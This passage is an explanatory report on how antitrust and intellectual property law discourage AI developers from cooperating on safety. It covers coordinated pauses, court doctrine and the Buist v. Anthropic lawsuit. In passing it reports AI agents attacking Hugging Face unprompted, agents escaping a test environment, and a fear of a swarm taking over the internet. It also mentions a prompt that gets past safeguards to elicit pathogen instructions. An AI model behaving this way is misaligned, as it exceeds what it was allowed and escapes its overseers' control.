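# How intellectual property and antitrust law can discourage AI developers from cooperating on safety

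## What cooperation is at stake and which laws apply to it

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but they also face common dangers. A model may help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, or its developer may lose control of it, and a weakness in one company's model can also appear in its rivals' models. Companies already cooperate a little against these dangers and could do much more. Two bodies of law affect how much they cooperate. Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, restricts agreements and conduct that reduce competition. Intellectual property law gives companies rights over inventions, written works and confidential know-how. A company can weaken or lose these rights by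 sharing what it knows.

Suppose two American developers, A and B, are each testing an unreleased model. Each finds that a type of prompt gets past the safeguards and draws out usable instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Neither knows at first that the other has found the same flaw. Something similar happened in 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Those weaknesses were in the mathematics rather than the models, and the statement doesn't discuss antitrust. But A and B start from a similar position, and they could respond in many ways.

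### Forms of cooperation

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists most of the forms that cooperation between developers could take. With publication added, and in rough order of exposure to US antitrust law from least to most, they are:

1. Publishing research. A company releases a paper, a test or a warning on its own, for anyone to read.
2. Sharing incident and threat information. Companies tell each other about accidents, near misses and attacks, as Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, were already urging them to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs exchanges of this kind among Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the startups are outside it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.
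3. Testing each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's models, but only on models already open to the public. Fear of regulators may explain that limit, Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests, though this is a guess.
4. Joint research. Staff of rival companies work out safety methods together, or build a model whose only purpose is to help test other models.
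5. Common standards. Companies settle on shared tests, thresholds or procedures. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
6. Pooling compute or whole projects. One company lends another computing capacity for safety work, or two combine their efforts. OpenAI's charter contains a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AI with broadly human abilities.
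7. Agreeing to delay models. Rivals commit to hold back development or release, for instance until they have fixed a dangerous flaw.

The order is approximate, because an information exchange that extends to prices and launch dates can be riskier than a well-designed research project. It also applies only to antitrust risk. Publication is the safest act on the list under antitrust law, but it is the only one that completely destroys a trade secret.

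### Why competing companies may do too little on safety, and why they may do more

If A spends three more months testing the flaw while B ships, B takes the customers and the public still faces B's model. If B waits as well, A loses little by waiting. Each company may therefore prefer that both wait but still decide to ship, because it cannot count on the other. Economists call this a collective-action problem. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that applies the term to AI safety, where all would be better off cooperating but each "believes it is in their interest to defect". Companies also have less reason to invest in safety because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it, and because a safety method, once known, helps rivals who did not pay to develop it.

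In July 2026, senior staff of several rival AI companies signed a statement about the pressure on every company not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists among the signatories Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's Shengjia Zhao. They help set the pace, so they should know about this pressure, but it also gives them an excuse for not slowing down. The response to a 2023 open letter is weaker evidence of the pressure. The letter asked all developers to stop large training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a simpler reason for rejecting a pause at the time: the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much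 about the risks, so there was little to do with the extra months. A company that saw no point in a pause would have rejected it even without competition.

Competition can also raise safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that almost every time a few recruits did so, the other companies grew more interested in the practice. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes building on this kind of pressure with common minimum standards and a market that rewards companies for exceeding them. However, this pressure depends on outsiders knowing what companies do. A recruit can read a published safety policy but will rarely learn that a company cut a test short to meet a launch date. Amodei also concedes that the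 race to the bottom is "very real".

Antitrust law has a legitimate interest in safety agreements because developers compete on safety. If two developers agree on a common level of testing, they may agree on a low one, and then neither has a reason to outdo the other. An antitrust expert commenting anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

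### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade in some way, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. Two other provisions are less relevant. Section 2 of the same Act prohibits improperly gaining or keeping a monopoly. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits anticompetitive mergers, and could matter if two developers combined whole projects.

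Section 1 applies only to agreements. A shared understanding between two competitors is enough, even if nothing is written or signed. A company that decides alone to hold back a model has not made an agreement, even if it hopes its rivals will do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must allege more than parallel behaviour to suggest an agreement.

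In a pending case filed in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs place most of the alleged coordination on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and leaders of the other three companies replied in public that they agreed. The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, so much depends on whether the essay and replies amount to a commitment or only show that four people had similar opinions.

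Once a court finds an agreement between competitors, which lawyers call a horizontal agreement, it has to choose a test. The per se rule condemns certain agreements without hearing any justification. It covers price-fixing, the division of markets and, ordinarily, output restrictions, meaning agreements to produce, develop or release less. Courts treat these as so likely to harm competition that a full inquiry would waste effort. Under the rule of reason, by contrast, a court examines the particular agreement and weighs its harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Most antitrust cases go this way. (For agreements that look plainly harmful but fall outside the per se categories, courts sometimes use a shortened inquiry, the "quick look".)

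If A and B exchanged technical details of the flaw, a court would normally apply the rule of reason, but it might not if they promised to delay both models. Under the rule of reason, only benefits to competition count, such as better products or faster innovation. A and B could argue that joint testing makes both models better, but a smaller chance of a man-made epidemic is harder to present as a benefit to competition. According to Just Security, public-safety justifications for restraints on competition "do not fare well" even under this more generous test.

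Several kinds of plaintiff can bring an antitrust case. The Justice Department can bring civil suits and is the only one that can prosecute crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency, brings civil cases. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own state's antitrust law. Private plaintiffs, such as customers and rivals, can also sue and may recover three times their proven loss. Felstead notes that, according to the FTC, private parties bring most antitrust suits, so assurances from the federal government remove only part of the risk.

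### Trade secrets, patents and copyright

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Protection requires no registration and lasts as long as the information stays secret. Training methods, unpublished test results and the workings of a safety filter can qualify. The owner can sue someone who steals the information or breaks a promise to keep it confidential, but has no claim against a rival who works it out independently. Since A and B found the flaw separately, neither can stop the other from using what it knows. If either publishes the information, both lose trade secret protection for it.

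A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally until twenty years after the application was filed. The invention must be new and not obvious, and the application must explain how it works. Inventing the same thing independently is usually no defence. If A patents a way of blocking the dangerous prompts, B may need A's permission to use it even if B's own engineers had the same idea.

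Copyright protects original expression, such as software code, a written report or the wording of a set of test questions, from the moment someone records it. It does not protect the ideas or methods expressed. If developer A publishes a paper describing a safety test, copyright lets developer B build its own version of the test, but B needs a licence or a legal exception such as fair use to copy A's code or questions.

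### Forbidding cooperation and deterring it

Antitrust law can forbid cooperation outright. If two AI developers agreed never to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both could afford more safety research, they would be fixing prices, which is illegal even when the purpose is good.

Much more often, cooperation is legal, or probably legal, but the law still discourages it. One reason is uncertainty. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.*, which Brookings quotes, the Supreme Court worried that cautious businesspeople would avoid useful conduct close to the limit of what the law allows. Another reason is delay. Just Security describes researchers who give up on contacting their counterparts because a lawyer's review would take too long. A company may also lose a right by cooperating. For example, A can lawfully disclose the flaw to the public, but it can then never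 again claim what it disclosed as a trade secret.

Specialists tend to see uncertainty as the main antitrust problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel about rivals who slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many of those still wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, printed selected answers without a count, so they only roughly indicate opinion. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a practising antitrust lawyer, also sees more room for collective safety work under existing law than the public debate suggests. The companies' leaders may disagree about this less than they appear to. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination on the pace of development are legally difficult and need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that the companies need not wait for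 an antitrust exemption to begin giving the public confidence in their safety, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Both can be right, since items near the top of the list need no exemption and the last one might.

Antitrust law punishes some agreements. Intellectual property law does not punish companies for sharing their own knowledge, but trade secrets reward them for withholding information, and patents and copyrights reward them for withholding permission to use what others can already see. Both bodies of law give a nervous company a reason to stay silent, and removing one reason leaves the other. An antitrust exemption, for example, would not give A any reason to hand B a filter that took A a year to build.

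### What A and B can do about the flaw

| Response | Antitrust law | Intellectual property law |
|---|---|---|
| Each fixes its own model and says nothing | No agreement, so section 1 does not apply | Each keeps its trade secret |
| A publishes the flaw and its fix | Little risk, since A acts alone | A gives up secrecy and may lose the chance of a patent; copyright in its text and code survives |
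| A tells B in confidence | Normally the rule of reason | A relies on B's promise of confidence to keep the secret alive |
| A and B test each other's unreleased models | Normally the rule of reason, with more risk because each sees a rival's future product | Testing may expose trade secrets, and the two must settle who may use the results |
| A and B develop a fix together | Normally the rule of reason | They must decide who owns any patent and who may use the code |
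| A and B adopt a common test for the flaw | Normally the rule of reason, unless the standard hides a limit on prices or output | A patent on the test could let its owner charge others or shut them out |
| A and B pool compute or combine projects | The rule of reason, and possibly merger law | Each brings in secrets and patents, and they must divide what they create |
| A and B agree that neither will release until both have a fix | A possible output restriction, with a risk of per se condemnation | Little at stake, unless checking compliance means opening up the models |

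Real conversations move between rows of the table. Suppose A's head of safety calls B to describe the dangerous prompts, which is an exchange of technical information. B's head of safety replies that B has seen them too and is thinking of moving its launch from March to June. If A's head of safety then says that A could accept June as well, a lawyer for a disappointed subscriber could call the result an agreement to delay. A bill that members of Congress introduced in July 2026 would protect some such delays, subject to conditions. Under current law, A's lawyers have a reason to prevent the call, even though the technical exchange was probably lawful.

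## Agreements to slow, pause or delay AI models

In a coordinated pause, several developers together halt or delay the development or release of models. A and B moved towards one in a single telephone call, when both seemed ready to settle on June. A pause to address the larger dangers of AI would need far more planning. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. The Institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. According to Felstead, the Institute's conditions would require well-funded developers in several countries to stop on the same terms and to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to decide beforehand what starts the pause, what ends it and who rules on both.

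An agreement to pause AI development resembles a cartel more than any other form of safety cooperation does, because the developers promise each other to supply less. The pause can improve safety only if they keep that promise, so lawyers cannot remove the restriction on supply without defeating the agreement's purpose. By contrast, developers that exchange test results can still sell whatever they like, and their lawyers can reduce the antitrust risk by removing prices and launch dates from what they share.

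### How a court would analyse a pause

A plaintiff first has to prove an agreement, which the Supreme Court described in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". A signed text would prove the agreement, but without one a plaintiff can rely on circumstantial evidence, as the government did in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain had sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to make competing cinemas charge a minimum price and stop showing double features. The letter listed all eight names at the top, so each distributor could see who else had received it, and most of them complied. The Court found a conspiracy, although the government had no direct evidence that the distributors had agreed with one another.

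The court would then ask whether the agreement restricts output. Companies compete on timing as well as quantity, so a delay can restrict output even if, as A and B might argue, customers will have the whole product by June. Car dealers around Detroit once agreed to close their showrooms on Saturdays and several evenings a week. The Federal Trade Commission treated the shorter hours as a cut in what the dealers supplied, and in 1992 a federal appeals court agreed that the arrangement was unlawful. In 1969 the Justice Department challenged an alleged agreement to slow innovation itself, accusing the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without a trial, so no court ruled on the theory, but enforcers have long regarded an agreement to innovate slowly as a restraint of trade. The carmakers were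 accused of delaying something that protected the public, whereas A and B would delay something that endangers it, but this difference matters only to whether A and B have an excuse for restricting output.

If A and B have agreed to limit output, the per se rule probably applies. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn output limits between competitors under that rule. The case is a little more encouraging for A and B than the quotation, because the Court applied the rule of reason to a cap on televised college football games, though it still struck down the cap. It chose the rule of reason because rival colleges have to agree on some things to hold a football season at all.

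A and B could also argue that courts reserve the per se rule for arrangements they know well, and that safety pauses between AI developers are new. *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) makes this argument hard to win. Groups of doctors had agreed on maximum fees and pointed out that judges had little experience of antitrust in medicine. The Court replied, in effect, that it had plenty of experience of price-fixing. Courts are just as familiar with agreements to release less of a product, even if AI models are new to them.

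Under the per se rule, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the pausing companies dominate the market, and A and B could not defend themselves with evidence about the pathogen. Their executives could in theory go to prison for up to ten years, but prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for secret price-fixing and bid-rigging, so a publicly announced pause would be an unusual target.

Under the rule of reason, a court would at least consider A and B's defense of the pause. Since *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the inquiry has usually had three stages. The plaintiff shows substantial harm to competition, the defendants show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff may then respond that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. At the first stage, A and B could point to developers that have not paused. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum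 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, whose open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are closing the gap. This fear would help A and B in court, because the pause does less harm to competition if outsiders can quickly supply what A and B hold back, though in that case it also prevents less danger.

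### National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States

A pause would most likely fail at the stage where developers must show that it benefits competition, because the Supreme Court rejected a very similar safety defence in 1978.

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, who designed bridges, office buildings and other large structures. Its code of ethics forbade competitive bidding, so members could not give prospective clients any information that would let them compare engineers on price. The client was supposed to choose an engineer by reputation and experience and only then discuss the fee. If they could not agree, the client had to start again with another engineer.

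The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society admitted the essential facts and defended the ban as a protection for the public. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to put less time and care into their designs and clients to pick the cheapest offer, resulting in structures that endangered public health and safety. The trial court ruled the ban illegal without deciding whether this was true. The society appealed, arguing that the court should have examined the evidence.

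The Supreme Court held that the evidence was irrelevant. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that under the rule of reason, courts consider a restraint's effect on competition, not every argument that might make the restraint seem sensible. Congress had assumed in passing the Sherman Act that competition leads to lower prices and better goods and services, and a defendant cannot escape the Act by showing that competition works badly in its own trade. The Court called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead).

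Stevens also responded to the point that engineers' mistakes can kill people. He wrote that the same is true of cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts, and that exceptions for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The society could still adopt ethical rules that helped competition work, such as rules against deceptive bids, but if it wanted less competition, it had to ask lawmakers. The Court upheld an order that stopped the society from calling competitive bidding unethical.

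A and B would be making almost the same argument about testing that the engineers made about design work: competition rewards the company that finishes early, so companies test too little and the public suffers. Even if they sincerely believed this and were right, it would not help them. Their lawyers would stress that the engineers' ban covered every job, including harmless ones, while a pause could be limited to a model that has failed a test for a specific danger. This difference makes the pause narrower and more sensible, but it doesn't make the pause good for competition.

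### Harm to outsiders and joint safety projects

Felstead suggests that a court might look more favorably on a pause triggered by failed evaluations and monitored by outsiders, because the worst harms from AI would be catastrophic and widespread, and would fall mainly on people who had no part in any sale. The economic reasoning behind this distinction is sound. Competition improves the qualities that buyers care about, and few buyers choose a chatbot for how well it protects other people.

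The distinction is a weak way around the 1978 decision, though, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, and the Court knew that. AI differs more in the possible scale of harm. An engineering firm can insure itself against a collapse and pay the victims, whereas a man-made epidemic could cost more than any developer could pay, so the fear of lawsuits would not make developers careful enough. That is a strong reason for Congress to act, but judges have been unwilling to act in its place, even for causes they respect. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C. had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that higher fees had led to better representation, but it still condemned the boycott under the per se rule.

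A and B would do better to argue that eight weeks of repairs gives their customers a better product. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court told the lower court to examine a dentists' association's limits on advertising more closely, partly because patients cannot easily judge dental work and might be misled. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court ordered a fuller hearing for universities that had jointly set financial aid for needy students, and accepted that wider access and a more varied student body might improve the education they offered. Buyers of AI cannot see hidden flaws either, and business customers do not want a model that an attacker can turn against them. But the argument only covers dangers that customers would pay to avoid, and A and B would still have to answer the objection that each could make its own repairs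 without an agreement.

Courts may also apply the doctrine of ancillary restraints. They weigh a restriction under the rule of reason if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint activity, even if they would condemn it standing alone. The federal appeals court for the western states applied this doctrine in *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021). AMN supplied hospitals with travelling nurses and used Aya, a competitor, to fill some of the positions. Aya had promised not to poach AMN's staff. The court ruled for AMN, treating the promise as part of the collaboration because AMN would have been reluctant to pass work to a competitor that could recruit its staff.

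Suppose that A and B form a joint team to find out why both their models give instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. The team needs access to both unreleased models, and B worries that A will learn from B's model and launch first, so they promise that neither will release an affected model until the team reports in eight weeks. A court might well accept that promise as ancillary to the project, because B would not share its model without it. The court would be much less likely to accept a promise to slow all model development for a year, because the team could do its research while both companies went on building and selling other models. The doctrine therefore protects narrow pauses more readily than broad ones, even though broad ones would do more for the public.

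### The Alaga and Schuett scheme

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out what Felstead calls the most developed proposal for a pause. It begins with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful. If a developer's model fails one, that developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Researchers then study the capability and put safeguards in place, and work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the developers set in advance. Limiting the pause to a demonstrated danger and giving it a defined end would make it easier to defend under the rule of reason. Alaga and Schuett still name antitrust law as a serious obstacle. They describe four versions of the scheme, which carry very different legal risks.

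| Version | What happens when a model fails | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, if no developer promises anything to another | A company that ignores the pressure can carry on |
| Pausing agreement | Every participant has to pause work on similar models | Highest, with a real chance of per se condemnation | A court may refuse to enforce the promise |
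| Mutual auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models and triggers pauses under a separate contract with each developer | High, though easier to defend | A court may treat the separate contracts as one agreement |
| Legal requirement | A statute obliges developers to pause | Little, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy | Lawmakers have to pass it |

With a mutual auditor, A and B each sign with the auditor and never with each other. Felstead finds this more defensible but notes that one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A court can also still find an agreement between the companies. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded leading toy manufacturers, one at a time, to keep their best products from discount warehouse clubs. Each agreed on the understanding that its rivals would do the same, and Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them. In 2000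 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that the manufacturers had in effect agreed with one another. A developer would probably sign with the auditor only if its main rivals signed too, and that condition would be the best evidence of an agreement between them.

The trouble goes deeper than the choice of version. Suppose that B would earn an extra $300 million by launching in March while A waits until June. B has agreed to a penalty if A catches it breaking the pause. If the chance of being caught is *p* and the penalty is *P*, B has a financial reason to keep its word only when

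*p* × *P* > $300 million.

If B has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $600 million to deter it. If inspectors inside B raise that chance to 90%, a penalty of about $333 million is enough. Without inspection or a penalty, B launches in March. A can predict this, so it never agrees to wait.

The economist George Stigler showed in 1964 that cartels face the same difficulty. Every member gains by secretly undercutting the rest, so a cartel lasts only if its members can detect and punish cheating. As a result, the terms that would make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would look for. A firm commitment proves the "common scheme". Rivals learn from notice of a failed test that a competing product will be late, and a duty to stop work on receiving that notice links their output to each other's. Inspection records show that the companies watched for cheating, and a penalty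 of $600 million shows how much they expected a cheat to gain. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire". A and B could leave out these terms and rely on goodwill, but that would return them to voluntary pausing. Keeping the terms might not work either, because American courts will not enforce a promise that antitrust law forbids, and A could not collect the penalty if B broke an illegal pause.

### Buist v. Anthropic

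On September 18, 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). The four plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Google's AI nationwide, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

The alleged offer is Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that each company first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety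 standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for others to do the same. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, and Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, set out the events on which the plaintiffs rely:

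- September 12, morning. Amodei publishes the essay.
- September 12, within about an hour. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI shares it with the words "Dario is right."
- September 12, later. Sam Altman writes, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and commits OpenAI to the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls the essay the right path and connects it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.
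- September 14. Altman says that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that OpenAI does not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation.
- September 15. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirms that the company has been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

The plaintiffs also allege private contacts. They cite the July statement in which executives acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since then.

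The plaintiffs bring one claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly is an agreement to restrain output and quality. They ask for treble damages, an order ending the alleged agreement and a jury trial. If they won damages, each company would be liable for the whole trebled sum and could not make the others pay a share, so even a company that played a minor part would risk a large loss. Levine reports that by October 3 the plaintiffs had served all four companies and none had responded. No judge had certified a class or tested any of the allegations by that date. The responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court had scheduled a first case conference before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins for December 23, 2026.

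### Public statements as evidence of an agreement

The plaintiffs in *Buist* say the companies made an agreement that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Most conspiracy cases rely on secret emails or a witness who changed sides, but according to Stan, these plaintiffs cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes.

Companies can form an agreement through public statements. In 2016 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit in which passengers accused four large American airlines of using public remarks about "capacity discipline" to coordinate limits on seats. Two of the airlines later settled for a total of $60 million. But those passengers could also point to seats that the airlines had cut, while the plaintiffs in *Buist* sued six days after the essay appeared and had no comparable slowdown to show.

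The obvious defence is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), which requires plaintiffs to allege more than parallel behaviour. Customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had told a newspaper that entering a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because the companies had good reasons of their own to stay in their territories. The replies to Amodei are more explicit than the chief executive's remark, since they came within hours and addressed a named proposal. In that respect they resemble the responses to the Texas cinema manager's letter in *Interstate Circuit*.

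It is less clear what the executives agreed to. "Dario is right" could be a promise, but it is more naturally an opinion. Altman made a definite commitment only to the first step, which gives evaluators access but doesn't slow anything. The second step would limit progress, and Amodei himself wrote that the law was an obstacle to it. Nobody in the published exchange named a rate, a date or a model to hold back. Antitrust law does not require exact terms, but a common scheme is hard to infer when no one could tell whether a participant had broken it.

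Fortune quotes Amodei as suggesting that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs answer that no waiver exists. They treat the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. That is possible, but a company that asks for permission may be trying to obey the law. If courts accepted the inference too readily, a careful company would be safer not asking.

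The private contacts could matter more than the posts, but what they covered is disputed. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane speaks of coordinating on safety, compares it with the airline industry and says the companies need no waiver. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing such a body before Amodei's essay appeared. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The talks about standards gave the companies a place to agree to slow down, though the talks themselves were not such an agreement. These accounts do not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against it depends much more on Musk's three words.

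The claim looks weak on the public record alone. But if it survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages and question executives under oath. Companies often settle to avoid this, and the risk of such discovery gives their lawyers a reason to discourage safety talks now, regardless of who would win at trial.

### Injury and damages

The subscribers in *Buist* paid the same price as before, whereas victims of price-fixing can usually point to a price that rose. Levine explains their theory that the companies sell paid plans as access to their best models and to continuing improvements, so if rivals agree to improve more slowly, a subscriber gets less for the same money. The plaintiffs call the difference a quality-adjusted overcharge.

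The theory has support in economics and law. Economists often treat lower quality at an unchanged price as a hidden price rise, and the Supreme Court has held that consumers who overpay because of an antitrust violation can recover damages. Those damages could be large. In a hypothetical case where the slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of ten million people for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the trebled award would be $360 million.

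Proving how much subscribers lost would be very hard. An expert would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement, and what the difference was worth to subscribers who use the models for tasks as different as writing software and finding recipes. A model may also be late because training failed, chips ran short or the company found a safety problem on its own. The plaintiffs concede that development takes months and that an agreement made in September had not yet affected the products on sale, but they say it had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release. The defendants could cite Amodei's statement in November that "now everything is happening faster" as evidence that development had not slowed.

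The request for an injunction avoids some of these difficulties, because the plaintiffs need only show a threatened injury. But although a judge could order the companies to end an agreement, the judge could not sensibly order them to improve their models at a particular speed, so each company could still slow down by itself.

Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California recently dismissed ChatGPT users' antitrust claim that Microsoft had harmed OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge also refused to send the dispute to private arbitration. The dismissed claim concerned a supplier's restriction on its customer rather than an agreement between rivals, so the ruling offers little guidance on whether the claim in *Buist* will survive.

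### The right to petition government

The companies addressed much of what they said in September to the federal government. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965, protects joint attempts to persuade the government from antitrust liability, even when the companies want a law that would hurt their competitors. In the 1961 case, railways ran a publicity campaign for laws that would burden the trucking industry, and the Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign.

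The doctrine clearly covers some of the conduct in the record. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July employees of competing companies jointly asked for Washington's help with a plan to slow down. The companies are also allowed to ask jointly for an antitrust exemption. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs accept this and say they object only to a private agreement.

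Lobbying the government does not make a private agreement lawful. The lawyers in the 1990 case refused to represent poor defendants to make the city change its pay scale, and they lost because they restrained trade themselves to get the law they wanted. The four companies would be in a similar position if they slowed their models to put pressure on Congress, but not if Congress ordered the slowdown after hearing from them.

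The doctrine is therefore more likely to limit the evidence than to end the case. The defendants will want to exclude Amodei's request for a waiver because it was addressed to the government. But in the 1965 case, the Supreme Court gave trial judges some discretion to admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose behind other conduct, if it did not unfairly prejudice the defendants. A judge could let a jury see the request without letting it find the companies liable for making it.

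### Anthropic's delay on its own

Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. Amodei describes such steps as voluntary and unilateral, and does not make them conditional on what rivals do.

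Announcing "We are waiting until January" is much safer under section 1 of the Sherman Act than the conditional pause that the Anthropic Institute described earlier in the year, because it doesn't invite rivals to respond. If a company says "We will stop if you stop" and a rival responds, the two may have formed an agreement. Fortune reported a similar case in late September, when OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a closed test environment. A company with its own safety problem has an obvious reason to stop that is unrelated to its competitors.

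The plaintiffs could still try to use the January date as evidence of an agreement. Courts look for conduct that would make no business sense unless rivals had promised to do the same, and a six-week delay in a race might seem to qualify. Anthropic would answer that it has long presented itself to recruits and customers as the careful company, so caution can benefit it even when no rival follows. The inference would be stronger if the other defendants announced similar delays without reasons of their own.

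A lone delay may achieve very little. The Anthropic Institute had warned that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted by Felstead) without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide an extra year or two, and six weeks is a small part of that.

Amodei also changed how he described the second step of his plan. In September, he said companies in democratic countries would coordinate limits on progress. In November, he said "democratic governments and industry" would work together to govern the pace, and he proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He does not give the lawsuit as a reason for the change, but if Congress set the limits, the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

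## Sharing safety information between competitors

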